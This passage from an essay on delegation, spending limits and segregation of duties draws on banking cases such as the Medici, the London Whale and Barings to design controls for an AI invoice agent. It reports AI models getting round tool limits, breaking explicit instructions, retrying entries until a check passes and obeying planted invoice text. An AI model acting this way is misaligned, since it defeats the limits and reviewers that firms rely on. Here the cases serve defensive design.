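A principal could also keep the decision and ask the agent what it knows. But an agent with different goals will slant its advice, and a principal who expects this will discount it. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal should delegate when its conflict of interest with the agent is small relative to its own uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control.

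A hypothetical loan illustrates the condition. The right amount to lend is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The manager knows the amount but always wants to lend $100,000 more. If head office delegates, it lends $100,000 too much every time. If it asks him for the right amount and sets the loan itself, it can't trust his figure, because he would inflate it. The most he can credibly report is whether the right amount is above or below $300,000, and head office then lends $650,000 or $150,000, the middle of each range. (When the right amount is exactly $300,000, he wants to lend $400,000, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying.) The loan is then off by $145,000 on average, compared with $100,000 under delegation, so head office should delegate.

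Head office cannot rely on any report from a manager who wants to lend $300,000 too much on every loan. Without reliable reports, it would lend $500,000 every time and miss the right amount by $250,000 on average. If the manager decided instead, every loan would be $300,000 too large, so head office should keep the decision.

Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to count against a common arrangement in which an AI agent proposes actions and a person approves them. A human agent who expects a veto has reason to propose whatever will pass. An AI agent has no such motive of its own, but it might learn to do the same if its developer trained it on approvals.

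### Information that doesn't travel

Even an honest subordinate may be unable to pass on what he knows. Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, argued that small firms with a single manager do best when information is soft, meaning that nobody can credibly transmit it. Large hierarchies do better when staff can easily turn information into hard facts and send them upwards. Stein applied this to bank mergers, where lending to small businesses falls sharply after a large bank buys a small one. The theory would predict this if such lending depends on soft information.

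Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied credit files on large corporate applicants, which recorded both the information that loan officers had collected and how the approving officer used it. The greater the distance between the loan officer and the approver, in rank or in geography, the less the approver relied on subjective information and the more on objective information. Liberti and Mian ruled out the explanation that the bank sent different kinds of applicant to different levels by using irregularities in the rules that determined how far up an application went, and by comparing files from the same loan officer. Frequent contact between the loan officer and the approver reduced the effect.

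In an earlier study, *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information*, Liberti (2003) tested whether delegation also makes people work harder. The study covered the corporate division of a foreign-owned bank in Argentina, which reorganised in September 2000. Some relationship managers, who look after the accounts of large firms, became senior bankers. They took full responsibility for their accounts and stopped reporting to a unit head, but their pay scheme stayed the same. Other managers kept a unit head who now had less time to supervise them. One unit didn't change and served as the control group.

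Liberti compared 1999 with 2001, using a survey in which client firms rated their managers from 1 to 7. Relative to the control group, the senior bankers' score for availability and time given to clients rose by 6% to 8%. They also received fewer complaints. The division's cross-selling, meaning sales of further products to existing clients, rose by 14% to 16%. This is some evidence against the possibility, which Liberti acknowledges, that ratings improved simply because the bankers took clients to lunch and golf.

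The senior bankers used information differently too. Liberti looked at the interest rate on working capital loans, which managers could influence most. When a senior banker held the account, a strong soft assessment, such as a favourable view of the borrower's management, lowered the rate by about 8% on average. Strong hard figures, such as a high return on equity, lowered it by less than 3%. Managers who still had to convince a unit head relied mainly on hard figures.

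This evidence supports Aghion and Tirole, but it comes from one bank. Some estimates for senior bankers rest on only 18 observations, and the bank did not choose whom to promote at random. The 1999 data also give some support to the older view that supervision prevents slacking, because managers who had a unit head to themselves scored higher than those who shared one. But the managers who did not share a unit head also seem to have had more demanding accounts.

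More hierarchy can make lending worse or better. *How organizational hierarchy affects information production* (2019) examined a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that became more hierarchical rationed credit and made more standardised loans, and those loans performed worse. In areas with a lot of corruption, however, hierarchical branches did better, because layers of approval made it harder for staff to use their position for private gain. A bank that cannot trust its loan officers may reasonably give up some of their local knowledge to limit the damage they can do.

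### What carries over to AI agents

The argument about effort mostly fails for AI agents. An AI agent gains nothing from having its favourite project approved, and being overruled doesn't reduce its effort. In the example of the $100,000 loan, suppose an AI agent does the manager's work and is always informed, however often head office checks. Checking a quarter of the time now raises the bank's average from $80,000 to $85,000, instead of lowering it to $70,000. The firm still has to pay for the checks, but it doesn't need to limit them to keep the agent motivated, or hand over decisions just to please it.

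The argument about information still applies to AI agents, though in a different form. An agent can pass on everything it has read, and it usually has no incentive to slant its advice. But its summaries can be wrong, so someone at the firm has to find time to read all the material.

An AI agent also depends on what somebody has written down. An accounts clerk may remember that a supplier's owner is ill and that his nephew has started sending the invoices, but the agent can't use those facts unless they are in an email or a file. A bank that moves a credit decision from a loan officer to an AI agent may therefore lose soft information, much as it does when it moves the decision to head office. Decisions that depend mainly on hard information are safer to hand over, because the agent can get that information and the firm can check what the agent did with it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly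 distinguish tasks by how easily their results can be verified. They argue that if a firm can't cheaply check the result of a task, it needs either an agent it has good reason to trust or expensive human oversight.

The finding about corruption in India also applies to AI agents, even though software takes no bribes. For the firm, an invoice with instructions planted to mislead the agent has much the same effect as a bribed clerk. This justifies a second check on the payments from which an outsider would gain most.

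### When approval is only formal

Many firms will want a person to approve whatever an AI agent proposes. That person has formal authority, but his or her real authority depends on how much he or she knows about each proposal, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that this will often be little. In the model, the value of a little more effort by the principal, here the approver, is (1 − αe)·B. If the agent is always informed (e = 1) and its proposals are worth 80% of the best available choice (α = 0.8), an approver who finds the best choice independently gains 20% of B. If they are worth 99%, the gain is 1%. The better the agent becomes, the less reason the approver has to look closely, and the approver will be least attentive when a rare bad proposal arrives.

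Time pressure has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole find that when delay costs money, a principal should investigate a proposal more briefly the more urgent the decision is, and should approve it without looking if the principal trusts the agent enough. They note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A payments manager who gets a list of 400 invoices an hour before the bank's deadline is in much the same position.

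The approver also sees only the options the agent presents. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. The vendor has some of that authority too, because it trains the system in ways that limit what the system will recommend, and the firm can't change that training. Park calls the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce its behavioural feasible set.

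To measure the range, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm must either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or halt production to find the source. Park first asked each model for a recommendation without pressure, then added a short passage about shareholders, a crisis or competitors to push it towards the commercial option. Park ran each version 50 times. The table shows how often the pressure changed the majority answer in dilemmas where the model had at first favoured caution.

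| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Cases in which pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two versions of Llama make the best comparison because they differ only in their training after the base model. Pressure never reversed the two commercial models' recommendations on physical safety or honesty. These models differed most on harm to third parties, where pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11%.

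Park also had the two Llama models rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. An invoice agent might make a similar ranking when cash is short and it has to propose which suppliers to pay first. A manager who signs the list without reworking it accepts the agent's ranking, and may not realize the agent has made one.

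Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiment does not support so strong a claim. The prompts were deliberately simple, and a full account of the facts might have changed the models' recommendations even though a line about a looming bankruptcy did not. The models were also small and are now dated. In addition, many firms would be glad to have an adviser that won't recommend running a contaminated food plant, however it is prompted. More practically, Park suggests testing a model on the firm's own kinds of decision before delegating them, and repeating the tests whenever the vendor updates the model. The tests would at least show the firm which recommendations the model is unlikely to make.

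### Choosing which invoices to review

For routine payments, a firm can calculate where a person's attention is worth its cost. In the invoice example, the agent pays 0.5% of invoices wrongly, a review costs $6, and it catches 80% of errors. Reviewing an invoice pays if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

0.005 × 0.8 × amount > $6

This holds for amounts above $1,500, so the firm should review the 1,000 invoices of $15,500 each and let the agent pay the 9,000 invoices of $500 each on its own. Review then costs $6,000 a month, and the firm still loses $38,000 to errors, of which $22,500 comes from small invoices and $15,500 from errors on large ones that the reviewer misses. The total is $44,000, compared with $80,000 if the firm reviews everything and $100,000 if it reviews nothing.

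In general, the threshold is c/(p·q), where c is the cost of a review, p is the error rate, and q is the share of errors that a review catches. Halving the error rate doubles the threshold. The next table shows how the best arrangement changes with the error rate.

| Error rate | Review pays above | Monthly cost with no review | Reviewing large invoices only | Reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
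| 2% | $375 | $400,000 | $158,000 | $140,000 |
| 0.5% | $1,500 | $100,000 | $44,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.3% | $2,500 | $60,000 | $28,800 | $72,000 |
| 0.1% | $7,500 | $20,000 | $13,600 | $64,000 |
| 0.04% | $18,750 | $8,000 | $9,040 | $61,600 |

At an error rate of 0.3%, reviewing only the large invoices costs less than half as much as reviewing every invoice or reviewing none. The firm should keep reviewing large invoices unless the error rate falls below about 0.05%, and should start reviewing the small ones too if it rises above 1.5%.

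The calculation depends on the reviewer having real authority, which here means catching 80% of the errors. Suppose a reviewer costs $36 an hour, so $6 buys ten minutes. Reviewing the large invoices takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. If the firm asks the same reviewer to approve all 10,000 invoices, each gets one minute. To save as much as before, the reviewer would have to catch 62% of all errors with a tenth of the time for each invoice. If the reviewer caught only 5%, the firm would have a record of a person approving every payment, but it would pay $6,000 a month to save $5,000.

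Whether a payment needs review depends on its amount, how often similar payments go wrong, and how much of the money the firm could recover. If invoices with new bank details go wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for them drops to $150, so even a $500 invoice is worth reviewing. If the firm could recover half of the money it pays out wrongly, the threshold for ordinary invoices would double to $3,000. For decisions that a principal can undo at some cost, Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and the principal steps in later only if the loss is large enough to justify it. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want tighter control over sending an email or making a trade than over drafting the email, because the firm can still change a draft. An invoice agent could prepare every payment on its own, since this doesn't commit the firm to anything, and wait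 for a person's approval only before releasing payments above the threshold.

The figures in the table are also based on the same error rate for large and small invoices. A firm that reviews only the large ones will not notice if the agent starts misreading the small ones, so it needs to check some of those at random. A supplier who learns the threshold can also split a large bill into several small ones, as people have long done to get around limits on what an employee may approve.

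## Setting limits on amount and scope

A review threshold determines which payments a person should check, while a limit restricts how much the agent can commit, to whom and for what, even when nobody is checking. Banks have written such limits for their own staff since the Middle Ages, and some of their worst losses came after someone got around a clearly written limit.

### How a bank writes down authority

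In June 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a new handbook on lending for its examiners. According to the handbook, a bank's lending policy usually names the people who may approve loans, change their terms and grant exceptions, and gives each of them a maximum, in dollars or as a percentage of the bank's capital. The policy usually also caps the bank's total lending of each kind and lists the types of loan the bank does not make.

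At many banks, a loan officer can approve a small, ordinary loan alone, but a larger loan, a loan to a weaker borrower or an exception to policy needs approval from someone more senior or from a committee. The OCC does not prefer one arrangement to another. A single approver is quicker and more clearly accountable than a committee, but lacks the committee's pooled knowledge and may not have the knowledge or ethics the authority requires.

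The *General Credit Policy* (2023) of Capital City Bank, in Florida, lists the actual limits for each level of approval. Each lender has a personal limit, and loans above it go to Credit Administration, a department that cannot originate loans itself. How much the department can approve depends on what secures the loan.

| | Cash and securities | Real estate | Other specific collateral | Unsecured |
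|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Administration can approve up to | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Credit Committee later reviews approvals above | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |

The department can approve ten times as much credit when it is secured by cash as when it is unsecured, because the bank can recover its money from the cash. Anything larger goes to the Credit Committee, which can approve up to $10 million per client. Above that, the chief executive and the president must also agree, and the board receives a report. Nobody at the bank may exceed the limit set by state law.

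Some rules apply to loans of any size. A lender needs Credit Administration's approval to lend to anyone on the bank's list of problem borrowers, and may not lend to a client with whom he or she has an outside business. Renewing a loan counts as making one, so a lender with a small personal limit cannot quietly renew a large bad loan.

The policy counts a client's total debt and defines the client broadly. If a borrower owns 25% or more of a company, the bank adds that company's loans to the borrower's own when it calculates how much it may lend. It also combines two clients' loans when one borrows for the other's direct benefit. Federal rules for national banks are similar. Under the OCC's *Lending Limits* (2023), a bank's total loans to a corporate group generally may not exceed 50% of the bank's capital and surplus.

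Capital City Bank also keeps each lender's personal limit confidential, even from colleagues. It gives no reason, but a customer who knew the limit could keep a request just under it. For convenience, the policy lets a Credit Administration officer approve a small addition, such as a vehicle loan, and tell the committee later, even when the client's total debt already exceeds what the officer can approve. These additions could become significant if there were many of them.

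The wording of a limit matters as much as the amount. The OCC's handbook gives the example of a policy that allows loans to businesses with a "reasonable" operating history, which leaves each loan officer to decide what is reasonable. An examiner can check compliance with a policy that requires a stated number of profitable years. But if a policy is very detailed, staff need exceptions all the time, and nobody notices the ones that matter. The OCC therefore tells examiners to look at how many exceptions a bank grants. A large number may mean that the bank is taking too much risk or that its policy is too strict, while none may mean that the policy is too vague to violate.

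### The Medici Bank in Bruges

The Medici Bank, which operated from Florence between 1397 and 1494, limited what its managers could do partly by making each branch a separate company. *A Modern Look At The Banco De' Medici* (Fazzini, Fici and colleagues, 2016) describes how each branch had its own name, capital and books, and treated the other branches as customers. Earlier Florentine firms, such as those of the Bardi and Peruzzi families, were highly centralised.

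A court upheld the separation between branches. In 1455, a Milanese merchant named Damiano Ruffini sued Tommaso Portinari of the Bruges branch over nine badly packed bales of wool he had bought from the London branch. Portinari replied that the London branch was a different company. The judge rejected the claim and left Ruffini free to sue London's manager.

Branch managers were usually partners with their own money in the business. In 1451, the Medici held 72% of the Bruges company's capital of 15,000 florins, and two junior partners held 18% and 10%. Junior partners generally received a larger share of the profit than they held of the capital. In Venice in 1435, the Medici put up 7,000 of the 8,000 ducats of capital but took less than seven-eighths of the profit. Each manager settled his accounts once a year and sent Florence a copy of the balance sheet and the profit and loss account.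 As majority partners, the Medici had authority over the branches but seldom inspected them. Fazzini and colleagues give this as one reason some branches failed, especially Bruges.

The contracts also restricted what a branch could do. The first man the Medici sent to Venice did well until he broke his agreement by lending to Germans, and he ended up a pauper. According to PBS, the bank's founder, Giovanni di Bicci, also banned loans to princes because nobody could make them repay.

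Authority ran out after a few years unless Florence renewed it. Grunzweig (1927), in *La correspondance de la filiale brugeoise des Medici*, shows how much this could matter while Giovanni's son Cosimo ran the bank. In July 1455 the partners founded a new Bruges company for a four-year term, with Angelo Tani as manager. Two years later, some pawnbrokers in the city went bankrupt owing Tani a great deal of money. Cosimo was so angry that he talked of closing the branch the following March. Portinari, then only an employee, wrote to Cosimo behind Tani's back to dissuade him.

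Portinari had started at the branch when he was 13. Cosimo apparently did not trust him and kept him from the top post, but he became manager in 1465, the year after Cosimo died. Franke, in *Between status and spiritual salvation*, places him among the friends of Charles the Bold, who became Duke of Burgundy in 1467. In a 1466 letter, Portinari defended his expensive clothes by saying that he had to attend meetings around the court or a rival might get the business.

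Cosimo's son Piero told Portinari to make no loans to rulers. In 1471, after Piero's death, the bank dropped its general ban on such loans, but Portinari's partnership contract still barred him from lending more than 6,000 pounds groat, the Flemish currency, in total. That limit was already generous, at twice the branch's entire capital in 1451. Piero's son Lorenzo later put the bad debts of Charles alone at 16,150 pounds. Another figure for Charles's debt in 1478 is 9,500 pounds, so the size of the breach is uncertain, but both figures are far above the limit on Portinari's lending to all borrowers combined.

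Charles died in battle in January 1477, and his debts went unpaid. Franke, relying on Raymond de Roover's standard history of the bank, lists the excessive loans among Lorenzo's reasons for ending Portinari's contract. The Bruges branch had also taken over the debts of the London branch, which had lent too much to Edward IV of England. Altogether the Medici lost at least 70,000 florins, while the combined capital of all their companies in 1451 had been about 88,000.

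The limit on Portinari's lending existed only in his contract. He controlled the branch's money, so nothing stopped him from lending more, and Florence depended on accounts that he drew up himself. Those accounts listed a loan to a duke as an asset until the duke failed to repay it. Portinari's 27.5% stake in the branch did not restrain him enough either, because he bore only that share of each loss but had all the benefit of his standing at court. He also held 45% of a separate partnership that kept the profitable wool trade when London's other business moved to Bruges. Dividing the bank into separate companies had protected Bruges from a merchant's claim over nine bales of wool, but it also let Portinari put the best business where his own share was largest.

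A stricter limit would also have had a drawback. Portinari's connections at court helped the branch obtain the toll on English wool at Gravelines, which never made much money, and a monopoly on selling alum in Flanders. Franke suggests that these local ties may explain what success the branch had. A manager who refused all loans to the duke might have kept the bank's capital but lost the alum monopoly.

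### Loan officers who tried again

Portinari exceeded his limit. A loan officer can also get around a limit by changing the figures that are checked against it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a major European bank. The bank had taken judgement out of the decision. Its loan officers entered hard information about each applicant, a computer used it to calculate a rating, and the bank rejected any application with a rating below a cut-off. The officers still had an incentive to get loans approved, because their pay depended on how much they lent.

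The system let officers change the entries and try again, and it recorded every attempt. Berg, Puri and Rocholl compared applications that at first fell just short of the cut-off with those that just passed. They found that officers made extra attempts where these could turn a rejection into an approval. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts shifted to applications near the new one.

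Loans that had needed more attempts defaulted more often than their final ratings implied, which suggests that officers were adjusting the figures to get loans through. If they had only been taking more care over borderline cases and correcting mistakes, the final figures should have predicted default at least as well as the first ones did. This evidence comes from one bank, whose pay scheme gave officers a clear incentive to adjust the figures. The OCC's handbook warns examiners about such schemes, because officers who are paid only by volume may sacrifice loan quality to meet their targets.

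Basing decisions on hard information therefore gives a firm little assurance unless someone other than the interested party verifies that information. At this bank, the computer always applied the cut-off correctly, but the people entering the numbers wanted a particular result.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured risk but left its limits unchanged for much of the time. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One of the office's traders in London took positions so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

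*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) traced how this happened despite several layers of limits. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. One limit capped how much the portfolio could lose from a small change in the price of credit risk. The office exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April.

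Another limit used value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20. The office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. In January, the portfolio pushed the bank over its limit for four days in a row, and senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model, which immediately cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio was no safer, but the office was now well within its limit and had room to add to the portfolio.

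JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff had copied data between spreadsheets by hand to run the new model. One formula also divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The bank went back to the old model in May. A different measure had indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the actual loss, but a risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as garbage.

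JPMorgan had much better information than the Medici, because its systems reported breaches daily, while Florence received accounts once a year. But each of the 330 breaches only triggered a message, and none blocked a trade. The people who received the messages could let the trading continue, raise the limit or question the measure.

### Limits for an AI agent

A firm can set the same kinds of limits for an AI agent. The table gives example settings for the invoice agent, whose firm reviews only the large invoices.

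| Limit | Setting | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $1,500 without review | One large mistake |
| Per payee | $3,000 of unreviewed payments in any 30 days | A large bill in small parts |
| Per day | $300,000 of unreviewed payments | Errors or fraud across many payees |
| By tool | Can read orders and submit payments, but cannot add a payee or change bank details | Payments to an impostor's account |
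| By purpose | Only goods and services on an open purchase order | Refunds, loans, gifts and anything else nobody planned for |

Small invoices total $4.5 million a month, or an average of $225,000 on each of 20 working days. The daily limit is a third higher to allow for busy days. It caps losses but doesn't prevent them. If the agent misreads the account number on the 180 small invoices with the unusual layout, it could send all $90,000 to the wrong accounts in one day without reaching the limit.

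Limits on the purpose of a payment are the hardest to write, because software can compare two amounts far more easily than it can tell what a payment is for. The firm has to express the purpose as a condition that software can check, much as a bank replaces "reasonable operating history" with a number of years. For example, the firm can require an open purchase order for each payment, provided that the agent cannot create the order.

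The payment system has to enforce all of these limits, outside the AI model. It checks each payment the agent submits and holds any that exceeds a limit until a person with enough authority releases it. The agent's login should not let it raise a limit, reset a count, or reach the money another way, such as through a company card or the firm's online banking. Several of Anthropic's models got around a limit on their web tools when it hindered their work, so blocking one tool is of little use if another can do the same job.

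All copies of the agent need to share one running total of payments to each payee. If the firm runs ten copies and each keeps its own total, a payee with a $3,000 limit can collect $30,000. The system must also add each payment to the total before releasing the money. Otherwise, if ten copies check the total at the same moment, each can make a payment that fits within the limit, even if the ten payments together exceed it.

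A limit written into an agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than $1,500 without approval", is useful but not enough on its own, because, as with Portinari's contract, the party it restrains also decides whether to follow it. An AI agent may read the instruction and still break it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the web form and as the language models tested by Köbis and colleagues sometimes did with explicit prohibitions. An invoice may also contain planted text that contradicts the instruction. Even an agent that followed every instruction could not obey a monthly limit if it handled each invoice afresh, because it would have no record of what it had paid the same supplier earlier in the month.

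Instructions and enforced limits work well together. The OCC notes that banks often put outer limits in their policies and tighter targets in their staff's daily procedures. The firm could likewise tell its agent to ask a person about any odd invoice above $1,000, and have the payment system refuse any invoice above $1,500 that nobody has reviewed. Most doubtful invoices would then reach a person before the system had to refuse them. A rise in refusals would suggest that the agent was no longer following its instructions.

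The European bank's experience is relevant because the invoice agent may supply the facts on which a limit depends. If the payment system releases any invoice that the agent has marked "matches purchase order", the agent is in the same position as the loan officer. It has no bonus to earn, but a model trained to complete tasks may respond to a refusal by trying again with different entries. If each attempt independently gives a bad invoice a 2% chance of passing, the invoice has an 18% chance of passing within 10 attempts and a 64% chance within 50. A loan officer would get tired or embarrassed well before making 50 attempts. The payment system should therefore check the invoice directly against the purchase order, and send the invoice to a person after a second failed attempt.

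Similarly, a firm may limit its agent by a risk score that a vendor calculates for each invoice. If an update to the vendor's model halves the scores, the agent can take twice as much risk under the same limit, even though no one at the firm has changed anything. The firm can temporarily run the old and new versions side by side and count how many invoices the agent could pay under each. Someone who wants the agent to pay more invoices should not be the one to approve the update.

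Banks that automate lending decisions already sort applications in a way that would also work for an invoice agent. The OCC describes systems that can approve an application, decline it, or recommend either decision, normally to a member of staff. Most unsecured consumer loans get an automatic answer, so the criteria for that answer are extremely important, and the OCC wants managers with the right authority to approve those criteria. Somebody senior at the manufacturer should likewise approve the $1,500 and $3,000 figures, even though nobody senior will see the individual payments.

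### Bills in small parts

Limits on single payments create an incentive to split them. If a bill for $15,500 is divided into ten equal payments of $1,550, the firm reviews each one, but it reviews none if the bill is divided into 11 payments of about $1,409. A dishonest supplier could split the bill on purpose. The agent could also do so without dishonest intent, if the system refuses the full payment and the agent looks for another way to pay.

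The threshold fails here because it applies to each payment separately. At the agent's usual error rate, reviewing a $1,409 payment saves $5.64 on average, less than the $6 it costs. Reviewing the whole bill also costs $6 but saves $62 on average. The payments are also unlikely to go wrong independently, since a false bill makes all 11 false, and a supplier who splits a bill deserves more suspicion than the average one.

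The remedy, which banks use for borrowers, is to add up what each payee has received. The firm must then decide how much a payee may receive before someone reviews the payments. Suppose the 9,000 small invoices come from 1,500 suppliers, each sending six a month. A limit of $1,500 per supplier per month, counting only unreviewed payments, would let three of the six through and hold the other three. The 4,500 extra reviews would cost $27,000 and save $9,000, so the firm would lose $18,000 a month checking honest suppliers.

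Under a limit of $3,000, the system holds none of these invoices. If a new supplier sends a false bill in 11 parts, the firm pays the first two, which total $2,818, and the system holds the third. Under the tighter limit, the firm would lose only the first part, so the looser limit costs it $1,409 more for each such bill. The tighter limit would be worth its cost only if the firm received about 13 or more such bills a month. If the supplier already sends six ordinary invoices a month, the system would hold even the first part.

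The firm also has to count payments by who receives the money, because a supplier can open several companies and bill through each one, as a borrower can take out loans in the names of several businesses. The firm can add up payments by bank account as well as by name, and combine companies that share an owner, as Capital City Bank does when a client owns at least 25% of a business. It will miss some connections, because owners can hide behind relatives or nominees, but the daily limit still caps what all the companies together can take in a day.

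If the limit resets on the first of each month, a supplier can collect $3,000 on the 31st and another $3,000 the next day. A rolling 30-day period prevents this. The supplier could still send two parts every 30 days and collect the full $15,500 in about five months without exceeding a limit. To catch that, someone has to inspect the records and notice that the supplier's bills are always just under $1,500 and have no matching deliveries.

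## Dividing a transaction among several hands

A limit caps what an agent can pay, but a false $1,400 bill within the limit still gets paid if whoever prepares the payment can also approve and record it. Segregation of duties gives these steps to different people. According to Delaware Banker's *Accounting for Success* (2025), the person who approves a firm's bill must not also write the check and reconcile the bank account. Dual control applies the same idea to a single step by requiring two people to act together, as when a vault has two locks and two officers hold one key each.

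### Three hands on a banknote

The Bank of England divided the work this way in the eighteenth century, when its clerks still completed banknotes by hand. Batt (2021), in *The 1783 proposal for a readymade note at the Bank of England*, reconstructs what happened before 1783 when a customer brought in gold coins and asked for notes. Each morning, a storeroom sent printed blanks to the desks that dealt with customers. Each desk had at least two clerks and a Cash Book, a register of the notes the Bank issued and those that came back for payment. The note then passed through three hands:

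1. The first clerk took a blank from a drawer and wrote in the customer's name, the date and the word "pounds".
2. The second clerk entered the note in the Cash Book, marked it with the book's letter and a number, and countersigned it.
3. A cashier sitting nearby signed the note, which made it valid, and handed it to the customer.

Dividing a transaction helps against error only if the later hands check the earlier work. If the first clerk picked up a £70 blank for a customer who had paid in £50, the second clerk and the cashier each had a chance to notice. A cashier who assumed that the clerks had got it right would have added only a signature. The division helps against fraud even when the others are not very attentive, because a clerk who wanted a note for himself had to get it past two people who might look, and the entry in the Cash Book was in someone else's handwriting.

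Suppose one employee in 50 would steal if it were easy. If one clerk could issue a note alone, there would be a 2% chance that he was a thief. If a theft needed three employees and the Bank chose its staff at random, the chance that all three were thieves would be one in 125,000. The real protection is weaker, because people who work together get to know each other, and a thief can pick his partners.

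Dividing a transaction among several people also made it slower. In 1783, a committee inspecting the Bank's business proposed giving private customers notes made out in advance, as the Bank already did for the government. An office upstairs kept between £100,000 and £300,000 of these notes ready. They were quicker to issue, but the Bank had to guard a store of valid money.

### When the checker joins in

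Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed collusion between supervisors and the people they check. In the model, a supervisor monitors an agent's work on a principal's behalf. If the agent gains from keeping the principal ignorant, he can share the gain with the supervisor in return for silence. Tirole found that such collusion can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the principal.

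In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a supervisor who takes money not to check from one who checks and misreports the result. They conclude that the principal can ignore the first danger when checking costs little and is likely to find something.

At the manufacturer, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong payments that result from honest mistakes. If an accounts clerk and the reviewer invent a supplier together and split $15,500, the review does not stop the payment, even though the file shows two signatures.

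An outsider can subvert two AI agents at once, without bribery or collusion, by planting an instruction in an invoice that both read. The second agent may obey the instruction for the same reason as the first.

### Barings

The London merchant bank Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995 because one man, Nick Leeson, could check his own work. He was general manager and head trader of the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore, and he also ran its back office, which confirmed and settled trades and reconciled the books with the exchange. The Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, in July 1995.

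Leeson had authority to carry out clients' orders and to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling it on the other. This carries little risk because the two positions cancel out. Instead, he made one-sided bets and kept them in account 88888. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study based largely on the Board's report, a systems consultant removed this account from the daily reports to London in July 1992 at Leeson's request. The account still appeared in another file sent to London, but nobody there analysed that file.

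Leeson's control of the back office let him turn losses into reported profits. On 23 January 1995, the hidden account, 88888, bought 3,000 contracts from one of the authorised accounts at 17,810, the price on the exchange. On Leeson's instructions, the settlement staff recorded a price of 18,815. This moved about 1.5 billion yen of apparent profit into the authorised account and an equal loss into the hidden one. A settlement clerk who did not report to Leeson would have had the exchange's price and no reason to change it.

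| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, up to the collapse | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

Closing out the positions brought the loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The group's capital was about £350 million. A quarter of the losses came on a single day.

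Barings had several warnings:

- In August 1994, its internal auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers". They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank. A regional manager, Simon Jones, told them that he would stop at once, but he kept all four duties. The Independent reported that a series of high-level meetings from October onwards produced no action.
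- On 5 January 1995, the Singapore exchange asked about a shortfall of some $100 million in account 88888. It wrote to Jones on 11 January, and he let Leeson draft the reply.
- Early in 1995, the outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, could not trace a large sum that an American firm supposedly owed Barings. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster*, puts it at $75 million, and the case study at $83 million. Executives in London were still calling it an "operational error" on 13 February.
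- On 27 January, the Bank for International Settlements asked about the size of Barings' positions. Management believed that they cancelled out.

London also had its own check on Singapore, because it supplied the cash. It sent Singapore $835 million in January and February. The requests usually divided the money equally between clients' trades and the bank's own, and staff in London saw that an equal split could not be right. The group treasurer blamed poor bookkeeping and went to Singapore twice, but the payments continued. The finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that nobody had tried to reconcile the requests with any known trading position (Hansard, 1995).

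Barings' trading and settlement were formally separate departments with separate staff, but they failed as a check because both answered to Leeson. Management had turned down the auditors' request for an experienced person to run the Singapore back office, saying there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. Small offices often have this problem, since dividing a job among three people costs three salaries. Running a second AI agent may cost a few cents per invoice, so a firm can now afford to divide work that it used to leave to one person.

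### Proposals written for an approver

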